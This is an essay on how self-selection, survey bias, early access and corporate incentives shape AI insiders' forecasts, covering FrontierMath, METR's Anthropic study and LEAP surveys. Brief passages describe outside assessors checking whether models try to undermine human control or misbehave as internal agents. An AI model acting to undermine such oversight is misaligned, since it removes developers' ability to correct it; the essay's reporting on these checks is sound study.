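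The effect of this selection depends on why people were optimistic before they joined. A student who noticed early that neural networks kept improving with more data and computing power had a good reason both to expect fast progress and to apply for a job in AI, so a field that draws in such students selects for knowledge as well as optimism. AI Impacts, by contrast, treats temperament as somewhat independent of knowledge.

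Progress since then has been faster than most experts forecast. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports an October 2023 AI Impacts survey in which researchers forecast when AI would be able to solve a long-standing open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, without human help. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2050, 27 years away. Less than three years later, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026), OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to one of those problems, Navier–Stokes, which about 10,000 of its AI agents had found in 88 hours. The researchers had all chosen to work in AI, so self-selection should have made them too optimistic, yet they were far too cautious. One famous milestone can't establish how accurate researchers are in general, but it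 shows that other errors can easily outweigh the effect of self-selection.

Changes in researchers' forecasts are better evidence than the forecasts themselves. Optimists being more likely to enter the field can explain why researchers are optimistic, but not why they become more so. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the date by which researchers gave a 50% chance of machines outperforming humans at every task moved from 2060 to 2047. The later survey covered more conferences and journals, but researchers from the two original conferences gave much the same answers as the full sample. New optimists entering the field probably don't explain the shift either, because forecasts didn't differ significantly with time spent in the field. Most of the shift probably came from researchers changing their minds after a year that included the launches of ChatGPT and GPT-4.

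### Sceptics and superforecasters

The same selection affects people who doubt that AI will advance quickly. Most of them do something else, but a few make a career of writing books and giving interviews about why AI will disappoint. If the hundred people who forecast the latest dates in the invented example did so, their median would be 2066, as far from the centre as the researchers' 2034. A professional sceptic's confidence is therefore no better evidence than an AI researcher's, and the sceptic may know less about current models.

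Superforecasters are selected differently, for their accuracy on short-range questions. The safest answer to such questions is often that little will change. Most governments, for example, survive any given month. Forecasting contests may therefore reward people who are slow to expect change, which could make them less accurate about a technology that improves as fast as AI. Still, a record of accuracy is a better qualification for forecasting than enthusiasm, and *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, an analysis of a forecasting tournament, points out that superforecasters may be less prone to groupthink than specialists.

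### Who answers surveys

A survey can add its own selection effect if optimists are more willing to reply. In 2023 AI Impacts reached 18,459 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal, and 2,778 of them, or 15%, took part. To limit this bias, AI Impacts offered $50 for a survey that took about 16 minutes, after a trial showed that payment raised the response rate. It also described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", though recipients could follow links in the invitation to earlier surveys.

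In the journal version of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025), Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues checked for participation bias by comparing random samples of 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents. They looked up each person's gender, region, citations, year of starting a PhD, and whether they worked in industry or academia. Most groups had responded at similar rates, but people who worked in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to respond as the average, and people in Asia were 84% as likely. Researchers who had taken their first degree in Asia expected human-level AI 11 years earlier than the rest, so the lower response rate in Asia probably made the overall forecast slightly too late, if it had any effect.

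The check also showed that only 7.6% of respondents had thought "a great deal" about when human-level AI would arrive, so people long fixated on the question can't have dominated the sample.

But the team could look up only public information about the people who didn't respond, which didn't include their opinions. A professor who finds forecasts of AGI interesting may have the same age, country and number of citations as one who finds them silly and deletes the email. If half of all the researchers expected early dates and 20% of them replied, while only 10% of the other half did, the overall response rate would be 15%, the same as the actual rate. Two-thirds of the respondents would then be optimists. The check would not detect this bias as long as optimists were equally common in every region and age group.

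The check also could not detect self-selection into AI, since everyone invited already worked in the field. Because people in industry were less likely to respond, the survey is least informative about the group that includes most insiders.

The wording of the questions mattered more than any imbalance the team found. Researchers asked for the year in which the chance of human-level AI would reach a given level put the 50% point 17 years away, while those asked for the chance by a given year put it 34 years away. That difference is almost as large as the 18-year gap between AGI researchers and other AI researchers in the MIRI collection, which includes predictions made in many formats.

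### Who leaves AI companies

Selection would continue after hiring if people sceptical of fast progress were more likely to quit than optimists, but the best-known departures don't fit that pattern. Jan Leike, who led work at OpenAI on keeping advanced AI safe, resigned in 2024 because he thought the company put products ahead of safety and that people were not taking the implications of AGI seriously enough, Fortune (2024) reported. *Another OpenAI researcher quits* (Nolan, 2025) quotes Steven Adler, a safety researcher who also left OpenAI, calling the race to AGI a "very risky gamble". People who leave out of fear of AGI usually think it could come fairly soon, so after they go, the remaining staff expect slower progress on average.

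Other people left for reasons that had little to do with forecasts. CNN (2026) reported that Zoë Hitzig resigned from OpenAI in February 2026 over its plans for advertising, and that some of those leaving AI companies that week accused the companies of downplaying the technology's shortcomings. A former OpenAI researcher told Fortune (2026) that a string of departures from the start-up Thinking Machines had "more to do with money than otherwise".

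One report is more consistent with the loss of sceptics. *Senior staff departing OpenAI as firm prioritizes ChatGPT development* (Criddle, 2026), published in the Financial Times, says that senior researchers left after OpenAI moved resources from experimental work to the language models behind ChatGPT. Researchers who prefer other approaches may well have less faith in language models. If so, the remaining staff would have more faith in them on average.

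These cases are a poor sample of everyone who leaves, because the news covers researchers who resign over the dangers of AI but not those who quietly conclude that the models are overrated and take jobs in other industries. Mrinank Sharma of Anthropic, for example, resigned because "the world is in peril", as he put it in a letter quoted in Tech Brew's *One exit after another* (2026). Many people who leave one AI company also go straight to another, which doesn't change who the insiders are. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) describes companies repeatedly paying to recruit from the same small circle.

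Researchers leaving the field can also distort impressions of the rate of progress. In the 2023 survey, 60% of researchers said their area of AI had advanced faster in the second half of their time in it, and 17% said the first half. Researchers who had given up on AI because their area was stalling were unlikely to be in the sample, so these answers probably overstate how common acceleration was.

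## The case that insiders are right sooner because they see models sooner

An employee who joined an AI company as an optimist, and who hears mostly about colleagues' best results, may still have a more accurate picture of AI than anyone outside. The public's sample is also biased, because models are often months old on release and companies withhold any they consider too dangerous to sell. The withheld models are usually the most capable, so the public can't see how far the technology has come. On this view, insiders' expectations look extreme only because the evidence behind them isn't public yet.

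Many people rely on even older evidence. Someone who tried a free chatbot last year, found it unreliable and never went back is judging AI by a model that its makers have since replaced.

Released models should soon do what insiders said the internal ones could do if insiders are simply seeing the same capabilities earlier, but should keep falling short of those claims if selected examples have misled them.

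### The arithmetic of the release lag

Suppose capability doubles every four months, on some scale where such ratios make sense, and a company uses each model for six months before releasing it. The best internal model is then about 2.8 times (2^(6/4)) as capable as the best public one. Yet insiders and outsiders see the same growth rate, a factor of eight a year.

An outsider who knows that insiders see models six months early can estimate what insiders have by extending the public trend six months. Insiders therefore have almost no advantage in forecasting while the lag is constant and the trend is steady. They gain one when progress departs from the trend, because they find out first.

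A changing lag distorts the growth rate as well. Suppose it rises from three months to nine over a year. In January the public has models from the previous October, and a year later it has models from April, so outsiders have seen six months of progress in twelve. If the lag grows by g months per month, outsiders see steady progress at (1 − g) times its true speed. In each row below, true capability grows eightfold over the year:

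| Lag at start of year | Lag at end of year | Progress outsiders see | Growth they measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 6 months | 12 months | 8 times |
| 3 months | 9 months | 6 months | 2.8 times |
| 9 months | 3 months | 18 months | 23 times |

Outsiders in the second row might write that AI progress had stalled. Those in the third row would announce explosive progress, although the company had only started releasing its models faster.

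A real acceleration also widens the gap between the models insiders and outsiders see, even if the lag stays the same. If the doubling time falls from four months to two, insiders with a six-month lead will soon see models eight times as capable as those outsiders see, up from 2.8 times. Outsiders will see the first sign of the change six months after insiders do.

Early access and hand-picked examples can both affect an insider's judgment, and either effect can be larger. Suppose the examples lead insiders to overrate their models by 50%. If insiders see models six months early, an outsider who assumes the public model is the best in existence is wrong by a factor of 2.8, while the insider is wrong by a factor of 1.5. If insiders see them only three weeks early, the outsider is wrong by just 13% and is more accurate than the insider. With these numbers, the insider needs a lead of about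 ten weeks to be more accurate than the outsider.

### OpenAI's o3 and FrontierMath

The best-documented case of a result that insiders knew first involves FrontierMath, Epoch AI's benchmark of several hundred original mathematics problems. Expert mathematicians typically need hours or days to solve one, and a model has less than a 1% chance of guessing an answer correctly. Until December 2024, the best score was 2%.

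On 20 December 2024, OpenAI announced o3, a model that works through a problem at length before answering. Candid.Technology's *OpenAI’s o3 model scores lower than initially promised* quotes Mark Chen, a research leader at the company, as saying that "in aggressive test-time compute settings, we're able to get over 25%". Test-time compute is the computing power a model uses while it answers.

A forecasting survey was open when OpenAI announced o3. AI Digest's *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* covers the 421 people who answered it between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025. One question asked for the best FrontierMath score at the end of 2025. Among those who answered before the announcement, the median forecast was below the 24% that AI Digest recorded for o3, so the typical forecaster expected a lower score after another year of progress than OpenAI already had. People who answered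 after the announcement gave much higher forecasts. The organisers had recruited through their own mailing list and networks, so most respondents probably followed AI closely, but those who answered early didn't know o3's result.

OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 of the FrontierMath problems and had access to their solutions, according to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. Epoch AI was still finalising a separate set of 50 problems whose solutions OpenAI would not receive, so nobody could yet check o3 against answers the company didn't have. Epoch AI also needed OpenAI's permission to reveal its involvement, which it got only ahead of the o3 announcement. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known who was paying. According to *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a LessWrong post, most people believed that the problems would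 stay fully private and that only Epoch AI would run the test. OpenAI could have used its access to inflate o3's score, but the access alone doesn't show that it did, and OpenAI denied having trained on the problems or used them to guide o3's development.

OpenAI released o3 on 16 April 2025, and two days later Epoch AI published its own result of about 10%. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's o3 AI model scores lower* gives Epoch AI's possible explanations. OpenAI might have used better software around the model or more computing power, and it might have run a different set of problems, 180 from an earlier version of the benchmark instead of 290 from a later one. OpenAI's December results had also included a lower score that matched Epoch AI's, but the higher score became famous.

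A similar gap appeared with o3-mini, a smaller model. *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results* notes that OpenAI reported o3-mini solved over 32% of the problems when it could run Python code, while Epoch AI's set-up got 11%. Testers at OpenAI and Epoch AI could each have tested the model honestly and still got scores that differed by a factor of three.

The best score on FrontierMath reached 40.7% by the end of 2025. Anyone who knew o3's result before the announcement could have beaten the median forecaster by predicting no improvement over the next year, though that prediction would still have been 16 points too low. The advantage disappeared on 20 December 2024, when the result became public and everyone else could revise their forecasts.

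The early result was a worse guide to the product. A customer who expected the released o3 to solve a quarter of such problems got a model that solved a tenth under Epoch AI's test conditions, though that was still five times the previous record.

OpenAI's 25% was also a poor guide to the rate of progress. The best score rose 16 points above that figure over the following year, but it rose 31 points above Epoch AI's 10% in about eight months. Differences between the tests make both comparisons rough, but the flattering first figure evidently made the next year's progress look slow. Anyone who had extended the jump from 2% to 25% in a straight line would have expected models to solve every problem well before the year ended.

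On another test, the early figure was a few months ahead of what models could routinely do. OpenAI had reported that o3 scored 71.7% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. AI Digest didn't count that score because it understood the result to be the best of five attempts. By spring 2025, models were reaching 70% on a single attempt.

### Unreleased models in late 2026

The sources who told Mills that unreleased models are far more powerful than public ones also said that recent breakthroughs had shocked the companies' own researchers. They mentioned rapid advances in mathematics, science, cybersecurity and AI research. These researchers already had access to unreleased models, so their surprise suggests that the newest models departed from the trend, which is when early access is most useful. But "far more powerful" can't be converted into months of lead, and Mills adds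 that internal models don't yet far surpass people in virtually every field.

Mathematics provides firmer evidence, because outsiders can check a proof without seeing the model that wrote it. In November 2026 a mathematician at Anthropic, working with an unreleased research version of Claude, presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that is more than 150 years old. People who knew only the public models had little reason to expect this in 2026. The usual reason for distrusting insiders, their company's financial interest, is weaker here because it doesn't affect whether a proof is correct.

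OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, published two months earlier, shows that the equations for fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. Live Science reported a dispute over credit. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of unpublished work by Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, and OpenAI denies having seen that work. If Buckmaster is right, the result is weaker evidence of what the agents could have found alone.

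OpenAI's roughly 10,000 agents worked for 88 hours, which would take a single agent about a century without a break. A subscriber couldn't have matched that even with the same model. Insiders therefore have both a better model and more computing power to run it, and these two advantages are easy to confuse.

*AI* (Parekh, 2026), an essay on how AI staff "live in the future", estimated the second advantage. A research run at Anthropic used 31 million tokens (the pieces of words by which companies meter AI use) in about 36 hours. A subscriber who used a $200-a-month plan to its limit would get about three million in that time. But the 31 million tokens would cost about $1,250 at the list price of the best public models, or $3,900 at the price of Mythos Preview. Many businesses could afford that today, but they can't buy the unreleased model.

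Suppose the public model solves 10% of a set of hard problems on a subscriber's budget and 40% on an insider's budget, while the unreleased model solves 60% on the insider's budget. Of the 50-point gap between what the subscriber and the insider see, 30 points come from spending, which an outsider with enough money could also pay for now, and only 20 come from the new model.

Rising spending can also distort an insider's sense of how fast models are improving. If a research team's budget grows tenfold in a year, its results improve faster than the models do, and the extra improvement stops when the budget stops growing. The figures for o3 may partly reflect this, since OpenAI's best score depended on a lot of compute.

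Early access doesn't always raise expectations. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared extrapolations from benchmarks with data on real work inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolations implied that models could handle tasks 33 times as long as OpenAI had measured internally, and 41 times as long as Google had. An outsider who relied on public charts could be more excited than the people using the models every day.

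### The assessors at OpenAI

Outsiders have reason to be suspicious when people with a financial stake describe models that nobody else can examine. One way to test their claims is to give outsiders the same access and see whether they reach the same conclusions. OpenAI and Anthropic have begun to do this, on very different terms.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026, names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Their work concerns alignment (whether models behave as their developers intend) and the safeguards that should catch models that don't. None of them is assigned to measure how fast OpenAI's models are improving.

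The terms differ between organisations. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes six people working inside OpenAI for four months to find out whether models try to undermine human control. Under the publication rules Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI may ask for redactions of confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo also can't publish what it learns in conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or the team can establish it independently. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers.

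Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot, starting in early December, that will give the nonprofit's staff access to a handful of models, at least one of them internal-only. The agreement forbids Transluce to publish results about internal-only models, which is the restriction that matters most for outsiders' knowledge of capability. The full findings will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. So if the team finds that an unreleased model is far ahead of the released ones, outsiders won't learn it from what Transluce publishes.

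Some researchers think this access is too narrow. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, pointed out in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal Slack. OpenAI told NPR that there are no standards for such assessments yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Access to Slack would help assessors judge capability by showing them what staff believe about the models, but it would also expose them to the same impressive examples that may have misled the staff.

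The pilots had barely begun by early December 2026, so they have produced no public evidence about capability.

### METR at Anthropic

For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had already given it access to their most capable internal models, including unreleased ones, and to the models' raw written reasoning. METR was mainly studying whether AI agents working inside the companies might misbehave.

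The later study at Anthropic dealt directly with the rate of progress. A METR team equivalent to two or three full-time employees spent 11 weeks at the company, from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens. Two weeks before the study ended, Anthropic announced that METR had employee-like access and that it was also working with two other evaluators, SecureBio and Accenture. However, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems and unreleased models.

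METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Scores on Anthropic's capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR wouldn't have been surprised by a true figure near 1.3 or 3. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI itself.

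*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz 2026) argues that the data from public models alone could be read as one jump when Mythos arrived, with no lasting change in speed. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) Internal data on unreleased models makes that reading hard to sustain and raises the estimated speedup from about 1.7 to 1.9. Early access therefore let insiders distinguish a jump from an acceleration while outsiders were still waiting for the next few data points.

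The advantage was modest, though. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), the LessWrong user dprkay redrew METR's chart in several ways and noticed that two of the internal models had the same dates as public ones. These two scored only 1.6 to 1.7 points higher, or about three weeks of progress at the recent pace. dprkay took them to be different versions of the same models, and thought a jump followed by a moderate acceleration fitted the data well. For those two models, chosen examples could easily have misled insiders enough to outweigh the benefit of early access. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which evaluated public models for METR, also found rapid improvement in the skills that AI research requires.

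According to Mowshowitz, the METR team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. People who weren't paid by Anthropic looked at its internal data and revised their views towards what its staff had been saying. This is the best evidence so far that insiders' expectations rest on more than a financial interest.

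Critics doubt that METR is independent enough for its agreement to count. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026), written before the study came out, argues that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke its access at will. Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. METR also disclosed that during the study one team member received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. These ties are a reason for caution, but if METR's staff had merely absorbed their friends' opinions, they should have expected the acceleration before they saw the data.

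A harder problem is that outsiders can't check most of the evidence. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and METR could say that it had done so. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers. The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. METR adds that much of it was open to several interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers were quite uncertain what to make of it. METR also acknowledges that it could lose future access if it criticises redactions, so evaluators have a stake too.

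The study did reveal a difference between Anthropic's public and private accounts. In its public risk report in August, the company acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the private version, which METR read, was less definite. Its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but considered a factor above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's main indicators.

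A factor of two matters because Anthropic's safety policy treats a doubling of the pace of progress, if AI is plausibly the cause, as a warning threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded from the published study alone that Anthropic had crossed it. Cotra works at METR but didn't take part in the study or see the redacted evidence. In the filing for its stock market listing, Anthropic said only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. This more cautious public wording suggests that Anthropic wasn't trying to exaggerate its progress, though it may have been trying to avoid alarm.

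## Whether AI company staff expect what their leaders say in public

Anthropic described its own speedup more cautiously in public than in private. With forecasts, however, people usually suspect that company leaders predict faster progress in public than most of their staff expect. Leaders' forecasts get most of the attention, so if they are unrepresentative, the public has the wrong idea of what insiders believe, whether or not the forecasts are accurate.

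Checking this requires forecasts from staff who aren't speaking for their company. Two surveys have collected some.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit, has surveyed the same panel roughly every month since June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the project, known as LEAP, and its first three surveys. The 339 experts who completed at least one of them were 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy researchers. The institute also surveys 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public.

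Each survey has five or six questions with detailed rules for deciding what happened. For a quantity such as a test score, panellists give the values they think the outcome has a 25%, 50% and 75% chance of falling below, and they explain their reasoning in writing. Experts earn about $167 per survey, plus prizes for accuracy, so they gain nothing by exaggerating their forecasts.

Murphy and colleagues found that the median expert expected much less progress than company leaders did. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said in January 2025 that by 2026 or 2027 AI would be "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things". He later said that AI could push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. By contrast, the median expert expected white-collar jobs in the US to grow by 2% by the end of 2030, well below the 6.8% that recent trends would imply.

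Murphy and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is loose, because nobody asked the leaders the panel's questions. They summarise the leaders as predicting human-level or superhuman AI by 2026–2029, but they also quote Demis Hassabis, who in August 2025 expected AGI "maybe in the next five to 10 years", which means 2030 to 2035, later than that range.

The comparison between expert groups is better evidence of what staff believe. If working in the industry made people expect faster progress, the industry group should have stood out, but it didn't. Of 408 comparisons between pairs of expert groups, 32 showed a statistically significant difference, when chance alone would produce about 20. Murphy and colleagues say this casts doubt on the common view that AI company employees are more optimistic than other experts.

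But only 20 of the 76 people in the industry group worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia, the companies whose leaders make the headlines. Staff of leading AI labs made up 18% of the experts invited but 8% of those who responded. The institute corrected for this by counting each lab employee who responded roughly twice, which works only if those who responded think like those who didn't. They may think differently. An employee who expects AGI in three years may not want to join a three-year survey that pays $167 a month, and one whose forecast rests on an unreleased model can't easily write down the reasons for it.

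### The dispute over the 2030 scenarios

One of LEAP's most quoted results came from a question about three scenarios for what AI can do by the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI can handle about half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person eight hours, write respectable short stories, and load a dishwasher in some homes. In the rapid scenario, it can finish years of research in days or weeks and write novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize. The institute first reported that the average expert gave the rapid scenario a 23% chance and the slow one 28%.

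Yarrow Bouchard objected, in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025), that panellists could not say they expected less progress than in the slow scenario. Someone who thought AI would stall had to choose a scenario that included dishwashing robots, and the scenarios offered may have led others to treat large advances as the minimum. One of the survey's authors replied that panellists only had to choose the best match, that more scenarios would have made the survey longer, and that some panellists thought the slow scenario had already happened.

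Part of it had nearly come true within a year. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), METR found in May 2026 that Mythos Preview could complete software tasks of about three hours with 80% success. Household robots were much further behind. In any case, Bouchard's objection doesn't weaken the contrast with company leaders, because if ambitious scenarios drew experts' answers upward, experts' real expectations were even further below the leaders'.

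The other objection concerned what the 23% measured. The institute had asked what percentage of LEAP panellists would choose each scenario at the end of 2030, not how likely each scenario was. The blogger titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, showed that these questions can have different answers. Suppose a panellist thinks rapid progress has a 15% chance, and expects 80% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 10% to choose it if it doesn't. The panellist's correct answer to the institute's question is then 0.15 × 80% + 0.85 × 10%, or 20.5%, rather than 15%.

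Many panellists probably didn't do this calculation. The question was three and a half pages long, and one superforecaster admitted misreading it. The 23% therefore mixes answers to different questions, and nobody can now separate them.

Ezra Karger, an economist who helps to run LEAP, defended the wording, saying that people in 2030 may disagree about which scenario came true, but anyone can count the panel's votes and score the forecasts. Karger also pointed out that each of the report's main findings rested on several pieces of evidence. titotal accepted that the error didn't invalidate the rest of the report, but would have asked for the probability directly and added a second question for scoring. By early December 2025 the institute had corrected the report, which now says that the average expert thinks 23% of panellists will choose the rapid scenario.

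The error probably made experts' views look closer to company leaders' views than they were. People who think an outcome is unlikely usually expect the share of a fallible panel that reports it to be higher than the probability they give the outcome, as in the example.

### What a few dozen industry professionals expect

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, used the same three scenarios in a longer survey between October 2025 and February 2026. They contacted 4,866 experts, of whom 147 completed it. After removing people who didn't meet their criteria, they had 69 economists, 27 AI industry professionals and 25 AI policy professionals. Most of the results combine the last two groups as "AI experts". All the growth figures below are medians:

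| Group | Average chance of rapid scenario | Yearly GDP growth, 2025–29 | Yearly GDP growth, 2045–49 | The same if AI progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 16% | 2.5% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Economists | 14% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| Superforecasters | 13% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| General public | 18% | 2.4% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

US growth had averaged 2.4% over the previous five years, so the AI experts expected almost no acceleration by 2030. Economists expected exactly the same growth.

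That is weaker evidence against the leaders' forecasts than it seems, because people can expect both very capable AI and ordinary economic growth. The AI experts' median growth forecast for 2025–29 was 3.7% if AI progress is rapid and 2.3% if it is slow. An AI expert who moved a third of their probability from the slow scenario to the rapid one would raise their growth forecast by only about half a percentage point. The economists explained that new technologies such as electricity took decades to affect productivity, and that energy, chips and an ageing population would hold growth back. Karger and colleagues found that experts disagreed mainly about what very capable AI would do to the economy, and much less about how soon it would arrive.

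The scenario probabilities are closer to what the leaders were talking about, and there too the AI experts gave only slightly higher probabilities than economists did, and lower ones than the public.

The AI experts also disagreed more than the economists did about long-run growth. The middle half of economists expected growth of 2% to 3% a year in 2045–49, while the middle half of AI experts expected 2.1% to 5.5%. So a quarter of the AI experts expected growth at least twice as fast as the median economist did. A sizeable minority of AI experts may therefore agree with the leaders, even though the typical AI expert doesn't.

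It is unclear how many of that minority work in the industry, since almost half of the AI experts were policy researchers. Even if the sample of 27 were perfectly random, the true median for the industry could plausibly lie anywhere between the eighth-lowest and the eighth-highest answers. If half of such a sample agreed with some statement, the true share could be anything from about 30% to 70%. A sample this size could show that industry professionals don't all expect an economic explosion within five years, but it couldn't detect a moderate difference between their views and those of economists.

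The sample was also far from random. The team sent about 2,200 invitations to industry staff, some of them duplicates, and got 30 completed surveys. The survey took eight hours on average and paid $100 an hour, which is low for a senior researcher at a leading AI company. It was also open to people who build products on advanced models, many of whom see new models no earlier than the public does. Karger and colleagues adjusted the economists' results to match the people they had invited. They did not adjust the smaller groups' results, which they warn describe only the people who took part.

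In February 2026, the LEAP panel took a shorter version of the survey. Its 126 industry and policy experts, a larger sample than the first, also gave a median of 2.5% for growth to 2030. However, they considered rapid progress more likely, giving it a median probability of 23%, compared with 15% in the first sample. Either the later average response date or the difference in respondents could explain the gap.

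### AGI by three definitions

In April and May 2026 the institute asked the LEAP panel about AGI itself. Google DeepMind's co-founders have since given much earlier dates. The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (October 2026) reported that Hassabis expected AGI within two to three years. Digg's *Shane Legg gives "Minimal AGI" before 2028 a 65% shot* (November 2026) covered a forecast by another co-founder. They did not mean the same thing by the term:

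| Who | What counts as AGI | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts | A commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour | 80% chance before 2100; if so, median 2050 |
| Hassabis | A system with the full range of human cognitive abilities | Late 2028 to late 2029 |
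| Legg | "Minimal AGI", which can do the cognitive tasks that people typically can | 65% chance before 2028 |

LEAP's 2050 date also makes AGI seem closer than the experts expect, because it assumes that AGI arrives before 2100. The median expert gives that an 80% chance, so their overall chance of AGI by 2050 is about 80% × 50%, or 40%. It reaches 50% in the late 2050s. As in the scenario question, experts were forecasting when most panellists would agree that AGI exists, which could be some time after it arrives.

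Legg's definition could explain much of the difference. A system that matched a typical person at every mental task would meet it. But that system would fall short of a top lawyer, accountant or engineer, so it would fail LEAP's test in almost every profession. Legg and a LEAP panellist could therefore expect the same models in 2028 and still give dates decades apart.

Hassabis's forecast is harder to explain this way. He has proposed testing whether a system trained only on what was known in 1911 could derive general relativity, which most professionals in the 90th percentile could not do. LEAP's definition is stricter than his mainly in its conditions on price and release. An unreleased model inside Google could meet Hassabis's definition of AGI but not LEAP's, however capable it was. Those conditions probably add years to LEAP's date, but not two decades.

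The LEAP panel's own answers give a rough idea of how much a question's wording affects forecasts. In February, the median expert gave a 20% chance to the rapid scenario, in which AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks by the end of 2030. In the spring, the median forecasts of much the same people implied about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039. The two achievements sound similar, but the dates are nine years apart. Hassabis's forecast is about 21 years earlier than LEAP's median. If nine years is a fair guide, wording accounts for less than half of that gap, and the rest is real disagreement about how fast AI will advance.

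Both sides now expect faster progress than they did before. Hassabis's range was 2030 to 2035 in August 2025 and 2028 or 2029 by October 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute asked panellists to rate AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale, on which electricity is an 8 and the rise of humans a 10. Over nine months, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The panel answered before AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem and proved the Riemann hypothesis, so its forecasts may have changed again.

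### From private belief to public statement

Even if every insider were honest, the public would hear an unrepresentative selection of their beliefs. Chief executives speak for their companies, and someone who expects AGI in 2060 is less likely to found a company to build it. Murphy and colleagues compared their panel with four leaders: Amodei, Hassabis, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* described such people as the AI leaders "with the loudest microphones".

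Other staff have more to lose by speaking. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise the company, and those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the policy after the news site Vox revealed it. Such agreements suppress criticism both from people who think the models are overrated and from people who think they are dangerous.

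Leaders also have to simplify their forecasts in public. Someone who gives AGI a 30% chance by 2028 and a 50% chance by 2033 can truthfully tell an interviewer that it "could" arrive by 2028. Readers will remember 2028, even though the same person's median in a survey would be 2033.

Leaders who are raising money have a reason to predict an earlier date. A commenter on *The case for AGI by 2030*, a post on an effective altruism forum, argued that these incentives outweigh any insight the chief executives have, so their forecasts are weak evidence. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, for instance, called superintelligence "in sight" while his company was spending billions of dollars to build it. But the incentive doesn't explain every bold forecast. Amodei's warning of 10–20% unemployment may have impressed investors, but it also invited regulation.

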